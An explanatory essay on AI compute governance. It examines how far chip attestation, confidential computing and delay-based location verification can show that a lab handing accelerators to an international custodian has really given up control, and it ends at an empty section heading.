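# Can AI chips prove that their former holder no longer controls them?

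## What would have to be proved when someone gives up AI compute?

AI compute is the hardware developers use to train and run AI models. Much of the writing on AI governance focuses on compute because it is physical. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that people can copy data and algorithms and share them around the world, whereas hardware is "a physical and excludable resource". A chip sits in one place, and whoever has it can keep others away from it.

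Giving up compute means something because a lab that hands over a chip no longer has it, whereas a lab that hands over a copy of a model still has the model. But the lab may still control the chip. Engineers run data centres over networks, often from another city, using passwords and cryptographic keys, which people can copy. A lab could ship every chip it owns to someone else and still, in principle, be able to log in. Other labs and states would want evidence that it cannot, and the question is how much of that evidence the chips can supply.

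Proving that someone has given up AI compute involves three parties. The former holder is the lab, company or state that says it has given up the compute. The custodian is the body that receives the compute and should have sole command of it. The verifier is whoever checks the evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines two bodies that might become custodians: an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would bring the largest training runs together at secured sites. The verifier might be the custodian itself, a rival state or an inspectorate. A custodian that checks the former holder's evidence must also satisfy other states that it is in command and is not a front for the former holder.

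Suppose a lab announces that it is transferring 10,000 accelerators to an international custodian. Each has the speed of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that researchers use as a common unit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put that speed at 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second, and the price of sixteen such chips at about $500,000 in 2025. The transferred chips would therefore cost a little over $300 million and could perform about 10^19 operations a second. Their draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. The 10,000 chips could reach that total in about 28 hours at their theoretical top speed, or in a little over two days at half of it. The largest developers have far more hardware; O'Gara and colleagues mention training systems of more than 100,000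 H100s. Still, a former holder that secretly kept the use of these chips for one weekend would have kept a significant amount of compute.

### Chips, servers, clusters and firmware

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and "chip" means accelerator from here on. A typical server holds eight accelerators, ordinary processors that feed them work, memory, network cards and a small management computer that lets staff switch the machine on and off or reinstall its software remotely. The invented transfer therefore comes to 1,250 servers. A cluster is a set of servers joined by a fast network so that they can share one job. Even a small cluster can matter to a treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins above sixteen H100-equivalents, so three servers in one building with eight H100s each would count.

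People control accelerators through layers of hardware and software around them. An engineer submits a job to a scheduling program, the program picks some servers, and the ordinary processor in each server loads the job onto its accelerators. Someone who controls the scheduler or the management computers controls the accelerators without touching them. Evidence from the accelerator alone covers only one of these layers.

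Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and governs its security functions. It runs first and can decide which later software the chip will accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. Whoever can produce that signature can change how the chip behaves. In practice, that is the manufacturer, not the former holder or the custodian.

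### Signatures and certificates

Nearly every proposal for getting evidence out of a chip depends on digital signatures. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message m, it computes

σ = Sign(private key, m)

and sends σ along with m. Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, m, σ), which returns yes or no. Changing one character of m makes the check fail, and with a sound signature scheme nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid σ without the private key.

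A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed this exact message, but not that only one party has the key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat key extraction as the main security issue in remotely checking a chip's location, because someone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

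The verifier also has to know whose public key it is using. It learns this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. Manufacturers arrange certificates in chains. The manufacturer guards one root key and uses it to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, which might cover one product line. It then uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for each chip's key. A verifier that receives a signed report from a chip checks the report against the chip's public key, the chip's certificate against the intermediate key, and the intermediate certificate against the root key. The verifier needs to obtain only the root public key by a route it trusts, and it can use that key for all 10,000 chips.

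Remote attestation uses such a chain. A device sends a signed report that proves its identity and the software it started with to someone at a distance. The recipient has to trust the manufacturer, because a counterfeit would pass every check above if the manufacturer issued a certificate for it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which describes attestation for ordinary processors, says the strength of the evidence depends partly on trust in the vendor's own infrastructure.

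### Five claims inside one announcement

When the invented lab says that it has relinquished its compute, it is making at least five claims.

1. These are the declared chips: each of the 10,000 serial numbers belongs to a genuine accelerator of the stated model, and the custodian has that accelerator and no substitute.
2. The chips are where they should be.
3. They run only software that the custodian chose, firmware included.
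4. Only the custodian can command them. This is exclusive control, the condition in which nobody else can run work on a chip, change its software, or stop and restart it.
5. The former holder kept no chips back.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The lab could deliver 10,000 genuine chips to the right building, running approved software, but keep an administrator's password. Or it could give up all control of those chips while keeping another 2,000 in an undisclosed warehouse. Evidence that settles one claim may have no bearing on another, so they are worth testing separately.

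The claims about identity, location and software concern objects a verifier can point to. An inspector can read a serial number, and a chip can return a signed report. The software claim is slightly harder to prove than the other two because it includes the word "only", and a report supports that only to the extent that it covers everything the chip loaded.

The claims about exclusive control and about chips kept back assert that something does not exist. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why such claims are hard to prove. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it may have to supply a great deal of evidence of various kinds and still leave room for doubt. According to the paper, inspectors deal with this by building the process around declared objects and sites, searching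 separately for omissions, and making use of the finite supply of computing power, since every chip they account for reduces the amount that could be hidden.

Because the supply of chips is finite, sales records can help reveal chips that a lab has kept back. If they show that the lab bought 12,000 accelerators and it transferred 10,000, it has to account for the other 2,000. Signed reports from the transferred chips add almost nothing, because they contain no information about any other chip. A small remainder would also be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a twelve-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. That is one per cent of the transfer in this example, and six times what the draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone run unmonitored. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted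 Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to record all data entering and leaving a data centre, but places undeclared compute entirely outside its scope.

The finite supply of chips does not help to prove exclusive control. Anyone who has held a password or key may have made any number of copies, and copying leaves no mark on the original. Harack and colleagues call it extremely difficult to show credibly that someone has not copied data, and a key is a small piece of data. So there is little point in asking the lab to prove that it kept no copies of its credentials. The custodian can instead change which credentials the hardware accepts and try to show that the old ones no longer work.

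To prove that the former holder no longer controls the chips, someone has to close every route by which it could. The former holder might keep control through an ordinary network login, the management computers, a firmware update that the chip still accepts, a licence that it can withhold, or a person sent to the machine with tools. Harack and colleagues liken such reasoning to proof by exhaustion in logic, which establishes a claim by checking every possible case. The method is sound only if the list is complete, and a hidden function built into the silicon would not be on anyone's list. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026) of methods for detecting such functions, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Exclusive control therefore seems likely to remain a matter of degree, depending on how many routes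 the verifier thought of and how well it could check each one.

### Chips that move and chips that stay

How hard all this is depends a good deal on where the chips end up.

Suppose first that the lab ships its 1,250 servers to the custodian, which installs them in its own building. The former holder had physical access only before the transfer. It may have altered chips, read out their keys or swapped in other chips, but after delivery it can act only from a distance. The custodian can count the chips, open a sample of them and decide which cables to plug in. Scher and Thiergart observe that such physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not yet fully developed. The custodian would then use the chips' own evidence mainly to check what happened before delivery. A rival state that is not allowed into the building has to rely on that evidence more heavily.

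Suppose the chips stay in the lab's building and the lab hands over only control of them. This could be practical because ten thousand H100s draw about ten megawatts, and a new international body may not have a data centre that large available. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above that size. But the lab's technicians would still be near the machines every day, and their instruments could reach the secrets inside the chips, on which every signature depends.

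Existing hardware is poorly suited to that situation. Ansari reports a finding by the research organisation RAND that the security features of current accelerators, which Nvidia designed for customers sharing a cloud, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". However well a chip resists tampering, it cannot give the custodian fully exclusive control here, because the building's owner can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten count this as a strength in a monitored data centre, since complete shutdown from a single point remains reliable when subtler checks fail. In the hypothetical handover, however, the party that was supposed to have given up control would still have that power to shut down the chips. The custodian could take over the electrical plant and post its own guards, but the more of the building it takes over, the closer this comes to moving the chips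 elsewhere.

### Mechanisms built to prove something else

Proposals for international agreements on AI already rely on chips to supply evidence or enforce rules. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Four include on-chip verification, four include kill-switches and three include licences that a chip's firmware enforces. Seven of the eight include at least one of these measures. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue of policies has no entry for showing that a previous operator has lost control of the chips.

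Harack and colleagues come closer, since they analyse agreements in which states transfer resources, including chips, to other states. They judge such agreements verifiable today, within political limits. But they examine whether the receiving state can show that it will not use the chips against the sender, whereas when someone gives up compute, the giver has to provide the proof.

Most of the mechanisms come from cloud security, export control and plans for supervising AI training. The table lists each one's purpose and the claim about a handover that it comes closest to supporting.

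| Mechanism | Original purpose | Nearest claim about a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation on accelerators | Security for customers who share cloud machines (Ansari) | These are the declared chips; they run the custodian's software |
| Location verification: timing a chip's signed reply to bound its distance from a known server | Evidence that owners have not diverted chips to places under export controls (O'Gara and colleagues) | The chips are where they should be |
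| Operating licence: a signed, limited permission that a chip needs to keep working at full speed | Enforcement of licensing rules for AI chips (O'Gara and colleagues) | Only the custodian can command them |
| Guarantee processor: a proposed secure processor beside the accelerator that checks and enforces agreed rules | Verifiable records and limits on training (Ansari) | The chips run the custodian's software |
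| Chip registry with a chain of custody | Control over the spread of advanced chips (Belfield) | No chips were kept back |

In some rows of the table, the mechanism only partly matches what has to be proved. O'Gara and colleagues present location verification as a cheap way for owners to show that they still possess their chips. A former holder has to show that it no longer does, and a chip whose fast response places it in the custodian's building may still be controlled from elsewhere. An operating licence lets whoever issues it stop the chip. If the issuer is the manufacturer or a government, the custodian does not have exclusive control, even if the former holder has none left.

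Another difficulty is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, according to Ansari, who sorted twenty hardware mechanisms by how close each is to use. Remote attestation already works commercially, but only on the assumption that nobody is physically attacking the chip. Ansari says a version that could withstand a state with physical access still requires research and development. A signed report is therefore considerably stronger evidence if the chips have left the hypothetical lab's building than if they have stayed.

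## How does a chip prove what it is and what software it runs?

Nvidia's data-centre chips offer remote attestation as part of confidential computing, a feature meant to stop the operator of a rented machine from reading or altering a cloud customer's work. The H100 is from the first generation to have it. Nvidia has published only an outline of how it works. To fill in the rest, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, recorded the traffic between an H100 and its driver, the program through which a server's processor operates the chip, and compared it with Nvidia's patents.

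### From a fused secret to a signed report

The procedure starts in the factory, which burns a different device identity key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can rewrite the key afterwards, and according to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key, and this certificate identifies the chip as a genuine Nvidia product.

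Each time the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware before running it. The chip also computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. Engineers call such a hash a measurement. The chip combines a fused secret with the firmware measurements to produce another pair of keys, the attestation key pair:

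attestation key = Derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

A chip that started with altered firmware would have a different attestation key, so it could not sign as if it had started with the approved version. The chip uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key's public half.

This gives the verifier a chain of five certificates to check:

1. the root certificate, which Nvidia signs with its own root key;
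2. the model certificate;
3. the provisioner certificate, whose key Nvidia uses to certify individual chips;
4. the device identity certificate, which belongs to one chip;
5. the attestation certificate, which covers the key that signs reports.

The chip supplies the device identity and attestation certificates, and the driver supplies the rest. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a tampered driver could supply a false root with false certificates beneath it. It checks each signature in the chain and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether the company has revoked any certificates, as Nvidia might if someone had extracted a key.

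If the chain passes, the verifier requests a report and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Nvidia's online checking service takes a nonce of 64 hexadecimal characters, or 256 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V2*. The nonce stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one, because a valid report that the lab recorded before the transfer would contain the wrong number.

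The chip signs its report with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also has a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those versions to download the matching reference manifests, which are signed lists of the hashes that Nvidia expects. It checks the signatures on the lists and compares the listed hashes with those in the report. If any hash doesn't match, the chip fails.

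### The processor's half of the evidence

The evidence so far covers only the accelerator, but the server's ordinary processor sends the accelerator its work. Gu and colleagues stress that Nvidia's confidential computing needs a trusted execution environment on that processor, a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Intel and AMD sell processors that can isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) in this way. The processor encrypts the isolated virtual machine's memory with a key available to neither the server's administrators nor the hypervisor, the program that creates and stops virtual machines.

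When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its image, the file that contains its operating system and programs. The processor can later sign a report that includes this measurement. The driver inside the virtual machine agrees on secret session keys with the accelerator to protect the data they exchange. Together, the processor's and accelerator's reports show that a particular software image, on a genuine processor, has a protected connection to a genuine accelerator.

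A verifier therefore needs both reports. In the documentation for its verification service, Trust Authority, Intel recommends checking them together and calls a check of the accelerator alone incomplete. A draft specification by Xia and Yu (2026), *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, would combine both results in a single token on Microsoft's cloud.

### Does any of it name an owner?

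The table sets out what a verifier learns from each part of the combined evidence.

| Part of the evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain and signature | A genuine Nvidia chip with a particular identity signed the report, unless someone has extracted its key | Who owns the chip |
| Nonce | The chip signed after the verifier's request | What the chip did before and afterwards |
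| 64 measurements | The chip's firmware and configuration match Nvidia's references | Who sends the chip work |
| Driver and firmware versions | Which of Nvidia's reference lists apply | Whether the custodian wanted those versions |
| Secure-boot and debug status | Whether the chip enforces signature checks at start-up, and whether its debugging facilities are open | Which passwords the server accepts |
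| Processor's report | Which virtual-machine image the processor started | Who can log in to the virtual machine or stop it |

None of these parts identifies an owner. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the results of a check, has fields for the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the maker of the firmware and the issuer of the result. Selling the chip or handing it over does not change its fuses or firmware, so reports from the day before and the day after the lab's handover could be the same except for the nonce and the signature.

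The processor's report comes closest to showing who can issue commands, because it identifies the software that sends them. If the custodian built the virtual-machine image, it knows which accounts the image contains. A rival state sees only a hash, so it would have to confirm that the image produces that hash and search the image for any login the former holder could use. Even then, the hash would not reflect a password added after start-up.

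The former holder may not need a login to the virtual machine. Suppose one of the lab's administrators can still reach the hypervisors on the 1,250 servers. At one in the morning, the administrator shuts down the custodian's virtual machines, starts others on the same hardware, runs a job for four hours and then restores the custodian's images. Every chip is genuine and runs approved firmware throughout, so the reports the custodian collects later that morning are valid. If the hypothetical 10,000 chips ran at their theoretical top speed, about seven such nights would be enough for a training run of 10^24 operations.

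This scenario is consistent with the security Nvidia offers. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the host, meaning the server and its software outside the virtual machine, and who can detach a chip, reassign it to another virtual machine or install different firmware on it. Confidential computing is supposed to keep this attacker from reading or altering a customer's protected work, but it does not guarantee that the customer can keep using the machine. Cloud customers can accept that because they know the provider owns the hardware. Exclusive control requires more, because it is defined to include the power to stop and restart a chip.

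The custodian would notice the four-hour interruption but could not tell from the next report whether misuse or an ordinary fault had caused it. It could request reports every few minutes and investigate each missed one. However, the former holder could also restart the chips with confidential computing switched off and run ordinary jobs, which require no report. If it left the feature on, the encryption would hide its job from the custodian.

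Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the protection during a session. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the chip's control processor but leaves some information about the command queue readable in shared memory. Someone who controls the host could change that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This could interfere with the custodian's work, but it would not by itself let the former holder submit its own commands, because the commands themselves remain protected.

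The researchers also scanned the H100's control registers, small stores that software uses to configure the chip. With confidential computing on, 99.78 per cent of the locations they read returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not documented what all of these do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why they need to stay accessible. A verifier trying to list every route to the chip would need the same explanation.

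### What runs after the measurements

The chip's measurements cover its firmware and configuration when it starts, but not the programs it later runs for users. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Nvidia employees, describes existing GPU attestation as a static check at loading time that provides no guarantee about what happens afterwards.

An attack by Guo and colleagues (2024) shows that a program can be hijacked even when its hash is correct. A program on a GPU stores the address it should return to after finishing a subroutine. If the program accepts too much input, the excess can overwrite that address and make the program jump somewhere else. The program's file is unchanged, so a hash taken when it was loaded still matches. A former holder that knew of such a flaw in the custodian's software, and could supply input to it, might be able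 to exploit it without changing any measurement.

WarpGuard records the path a program takes as it runs and compares it with a map of permitted paths. A GPU runs thousands of threads, or parallel strands of a program, at once, so recording every thread's path would produce far too much data. But Nvidia's hardware runs threads in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so one thread can keep the record for its group. WarpGuard also checks which GPU program each part of the CPU's software launches, to catch an attacker who swaps one approved program for another.

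Lindenmeier and colleagues' prototype is still far from ready for use in a handover. They built it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and they assume that the operating system and drivers are trustworthy, but a former holder with administrator access might control both.

#### Property attestation

A machine can also sign a statement about a particular piece of work. In property attestation, the signed evidence ties an operation to its inputs and outputs, for example by showing that a given training program produced a given model from a given data set. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for large language models, built with an Intel processor and one H100.

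Someone sends the machine a request that names the operation and includes a fresh challenge. Software inside a confidential virtual machine hashes the inputs as it loads them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. It puts the operation's name, the challenge and the hashes into the processor's report, along with evidence from the accelerator. The processor's security software then signs everything. A verifier can compare the hashes with published values without seeing the model or the data.

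Large data sets complicate this because they do not fit in the virtual machine's protected memory. If the software hashed a data set on disk and then began training, someone who controlled the host could replace records in between. PAL\*M instead hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Since training programs usually read records in random order, it combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

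H = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n)

Here h turns a record and its position in the data set into a large number, and the multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. A record that the program reads twice contributes two factors. Replacing or moving a record changes the product.

Chantasantitam and colleagues compared running times with and without these measurements. Both versions ran with confidential computing on, so the difference is only the time that property attestation adds.

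| Operation | Without property attestation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in protected memory | 401.60 minutes | 401.65 minutes |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 minutes | 425.03 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.07 minutes | 261.74 minutes |
| Computing statistics on a data set on disk | 331.73 minutes | 576.97 minutes |
| Single-prompt inference, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 seconds | 43.31 seconds |
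| Session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 seconds | 256.19 seconds |

Nearly all the extra time is spent hashing. Producing the signed evidence took about 0.7 to 1.6 seconds in every test. Hashing a record from disk took roughly 2.5 milliseconds regardless of the operation, so it adds proportionally little time when the machine does a lot of work on each record, as in training. GPT-2 is small by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and a larger model would do more work per record.

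A custodian could use property attestation to show other states what it had done with the chips, which ordinary attestation cannot do. It could not show that the chips had done nothing else, because an operator can run a job without requesting any evidence about it. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their property attestation protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches a formal model for possible attacks. Their model treats the accelerator and the virtual machine as a fixed pair, so the analysis does not cover someone reassigning the accelerator, which is the case that matters most here.

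### From one chip to a cluster

Older papers often describe confidential computing on GPUs as limited to one chip. Gu and colleagues could connect only one of their server's eight H100s to a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia later released software that allows several H100s in one virtual machine. The software encrypts traffic between the processor and the accelerators, but it leaves traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the accelerators, unencrypted for speed.

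The limit no longer applies to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran training and inference on eight B200 chips in one server, with NVLink encryption on. They ran each job twice on the same machine and disks, changing only whether confidential computing was active.

Training took about 10 to 13 per cent longer in the standard 16-bit number format. With a dense model of 41 billion parameters, the time rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. In an 8-bit format, training took 24 per cent longer. Asad and Grunseid attribute the training overhead entirely to encrypted communication between the chips, since the arithmetic ran as fast as before. In their tests, encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent and made small transfers take about four times as long.

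Confidential computing slowed chips less when they served a finished model. A model of 229 billion parameters lost about 3 per cent of its speed across eight chips and 1.5 per cent across four, although the loss reached 14 per cent when the answers were short. Some software settings caused much larger losses. With unmodified serving software, a single chip lost between 34 and 39 per cent, because confidential computing forced it to wait while each result was copied back to the processor. Asad and Grunseid changed the software to copy results in the background, and in a test with a different model the loss fell below 1 per cent.

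Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software and so benefits from low overhead figures, though the paired design makes their comparison fairly convincing. They assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead, without timing attestation. They also tested only within one server. Large training runs spread across many servers, where accelerators normally exchange data directly through the network cards. Confidential computing blocks that direct route, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. No one has measured how much this slows a large training run. If the overhead were no worse than inside one server, a custodian with 10,000 chips would lose about as much training capacity as it would by giving up 900 to 1,150 of them.

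Collecting reports from many chips is easier than protecting the traffic between them. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight accelerators in one request, so 1,250 requests would cover the hypothetical transfer. Nvidia's service returns an overall result and a separate set of claims for each device, according to its documentation. A verifier can also check the switches that connect accelerators inside a server. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* includes optional identifiers for the links between switches and accelerators, which could help a verifier confirm that a group of chips belongs to the same server.

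A cluster also needs a way to act on the results. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) proposes one for Kubernetes, a widely used program for distributing work across servers. A central service checks each machine's evidence and gives network certificates only to machines that pass. Machines without a certificate cannot join the protected network. Each machine also compares the software it receives with a signed list and refuses anything not on it.

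This would help in a handover. If only the custodian could sign the list, the custodian's machines would reject a job from a former holder that still controlled the scheduler. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the former holder could still withhold work from the machines or shut them down. They also assume that whoever houses the machines will not attack them physically, so the design suits chips that have left the lab's building.

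### Ten thousand valid reports

If all 10,000 accelerators and the processors in all 1,250 servers return valid reports, those reports support the five claims in the lab's announcement to very different degrees.

The reports substantially support the claim about software. They show that every chip started with firmware that Nvidia approved, and that every server started an image that the custodian can recognise as its own. They do not show that only this software ran, because they leave out the servers' management computers and whatever ran between sessions. The custodian can also choose only firmware versions that Nvidia has signed.

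Attestation provides much weaker evidence that the custodian has exclusive control. While the custodian's virtual machines are running, the former holder should be unable to read their work or submit its own work through them. But attestation reports do not show that the former holder has lost the power to stop those virtual machines and start others. To establish that, the custodian would have to take over the hypervisors, the management computers and the scheduler, and replace every credential they accept. Attestation is most useful after this takeover, when the custodian can use it to check that nobody has changed the software it installed.

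The reports give strong evidence that the declared chips exist, but they don't help find chips that the lab kept back. Each chip signs with its own key, so 10,000 different identities mean 10,000 genuine accelerators, provided that nobody has extracted their keys. The verifier would also need a list that matches the declared serial numbers to those identities. The reports don't prove that the custodian has the chips, because a report is a short message that anyone can forward over a network, and it contains nothing that shows where the chip was when it signed. A custodian that plugs in the servers and requests the reports itself can confirm that it has the chips, but a verifier in another country would receive the same valid reports if the chips had never left the lab.

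## Can a chip prove where it is?

Attestation reports contain no evidence of where a chip is, but timing can provide some. If a verifier sends a chip a challenge and the signed reply comes back quickly enough, the chip must be nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Researchers call this delay-based location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) examines it in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that is mainly about catching smugglers.

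A chip could work out its position from GPS signals and sign the result, but the signals often fail to reach equipment inside a data centre. They can also be faked, and IAPS cites researchers who did so with about $200 of equipment. A chip that picked up fake signals would sign a false position with a valid signature.

### From a delay to a distance

The verifier needs a landmark, which is a server whose location it knows and whose clock it trusts. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts timing. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The signal has made the journey in both directions, so

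distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. In 2 milliseconds it can go 200 km out and 200 km back, so a chip that replies in that time must be inside a circle of radius 200 km around the landmark. Each further landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because cables rarely run straight and every router on the way adds a delay. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. The time the chip takes to sign also counts, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum. The landmark has to time a short exchange, because a full attestation report would take far too long. The PAL\*M system needed at least 0.7 seconds to produce its signed evidence, which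 would add 70,000 km, more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

Most accelerators cannot run that exchange themselves. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that the server's ordinary processor has to handle the network connection for them. The accelerator must sign each reply, and the processor must only pass it on. If the processor could sign replies itself, the landmark would be timing the processor, and the accelerator could be anywhere. The outline also recommends repeating each measurement, typically 20 times, and keeping the shortest time, because congestion can only slow a reply.

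### Fast replies and slow ones

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

IAPS illustrates this with real network delays to a landmark in Osaka. Messages from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the sender within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the sender within 4,848 km. That range includes Japan and much of China, so a verifier who saw only the slower time could not tell whether the chip was in Shanghai or in Tokyo with a poor connection.

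Poor connections are common. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An operator can also delay replies on purpose. The sensible rule is to set a time limit and treat any slower reply as a failure to prove anything.

Timing chips' replies suits a handover fairly well, because the custodian wants to prove that the chips have arrived. Suppose the custodian's data centre is 800 km from the lab's, and the verifier has a landmark in the custodian's city. A chip still at the lab would take at least 8 milliseconds to reply. If all 10,000 chips reply within 2 milliseconds, they are all within 200 km of the landmark, so none is still at the lab. The lab can prove that a chip has left only by helping to prove that it is somewhere else. A lab that had secretly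 kept the chips would have to speed up their replies, which is much harder than delaying them.

If the two buildings are closer together, the landmark has to be closer to the chips. If the lab were 50 km from the landmark, only a reply in under half a millisecond would show that the chips weren't at the lab. If the chips stay in the lab's building and only control of them changes, timing could show only that nobody had moved them far.

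Even a fast reply doesn't show who controls a chip. American export controls have run into the same problem, because foreign customers who could not buy restricted chips rented them in overseas data centres instead. Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, reports that the US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access that November.

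### How precisely can timing place a chip?

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) compared the location each provider claimed for its rented GPUs with timing measurements from public landmarks. They then checked whether the same measurements ruled out 11 false locations elsewhere in the world.

| Rented machine | Landmarks that gave a time | Tightest maximum distance | False locations ruled out |
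|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The measurements placed the server in Sofia only on roughly the right continent and could not exclude Reykjavik. The B200 result was much tighter because one landmark was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. When Alpay and Alpay combined all the B200 measurements, the result was within 44 km of the claimed data centre. They had to discard one landmark whose measured time was impossibly short, probably because its listed location was wrong.

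A landmark's distance from the chip therefore matters more than the total number of landmarks. A verifier looking for smuggled chips doesn't know where they are, so it needs landmarks all over the world. In a handover, the custodian declares the building in advance, so the verifier can put its landmarks around that building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a kind of guarantee processor, notes that a landmark very close to a chip could locate it very precisely. The landmark could be another guarantee processor in a neighbouring machine.

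A custodian might not want to publish the exact location of a valuable data centre. The same proposal could avoid this by having the guarantee processor send the challenge and time the landmark's reply. The processor could then sign a limited statement, for example that the chip is in a permitted area, without identifying the chip to the landmark. The verifier would have to trust the guarantee processor's clock and software as well as its key.

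### Cheating the clock

Most research on locating computers by how long they take to reply assumes that the owner won't try very hard to deceive anyone, but a state or a large lab might. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010), who selectively added delays to move a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Their method works against systems that estimate a computer's most likely position. It cannot make a distant chip meet a strict time limit, because it only slows replies.

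Dark fibre, which is spare cable that a customer can lease for private use, can make a chip seem closer than it is. Some systems allow for the usual detours and congestion when converting reply times into distances, which gives a smaller circle than the speed of light alone would justify. A private cable has little congestion, so replies arrive faster than those systems allow for. IAPS estimates that a suitable line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone hiding a large cluster.

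Dark fibre still cannot make a chip seem closer than the formula above allows, since light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one. A radio or laser link through the air could, because its signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second. The verifier can allow for this by using the higher speed in the formula, which raises the maximum distance for a 2-millisecond reply from 200 km to 300 km. IAPS warns that such a strict test would often fail chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time. That is a serious problem for a global network with widely spaced landmarks, but much less of one for a custodian with a landmark in its own city. In the example above, a 300 km limit would still exclude a lab 800 km away.

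An attacker could also take over the landmarks. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. In a handover between rival parties, each would probably want to run some landmarks itself and accept a location only if its own measurements supported it. A landmark inside the custodian's building would give a precise location, but a foreign government would need some assurance that the custodian had not moved it or altered its clock.

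#### A copied key

The lab could keep the chips and put a small computer in the custodian's city to answer for them. If this computer forwards each challenge to the real chip 800 km away, the reply still takes at least 8 milliseconds, so forwarding doesn't help the lab. But if the lab has extracted the chip's key, the small computer can sign replies itself and pass the test wherever the chip is.

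James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that Nvidia's key is inside the silicon and very hard to remove without specialised tools. But a former holder may have had years to extract it. The custodian could detect this by opening the servers, but a distant verifier relying on timing alone could not.

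#### Silence

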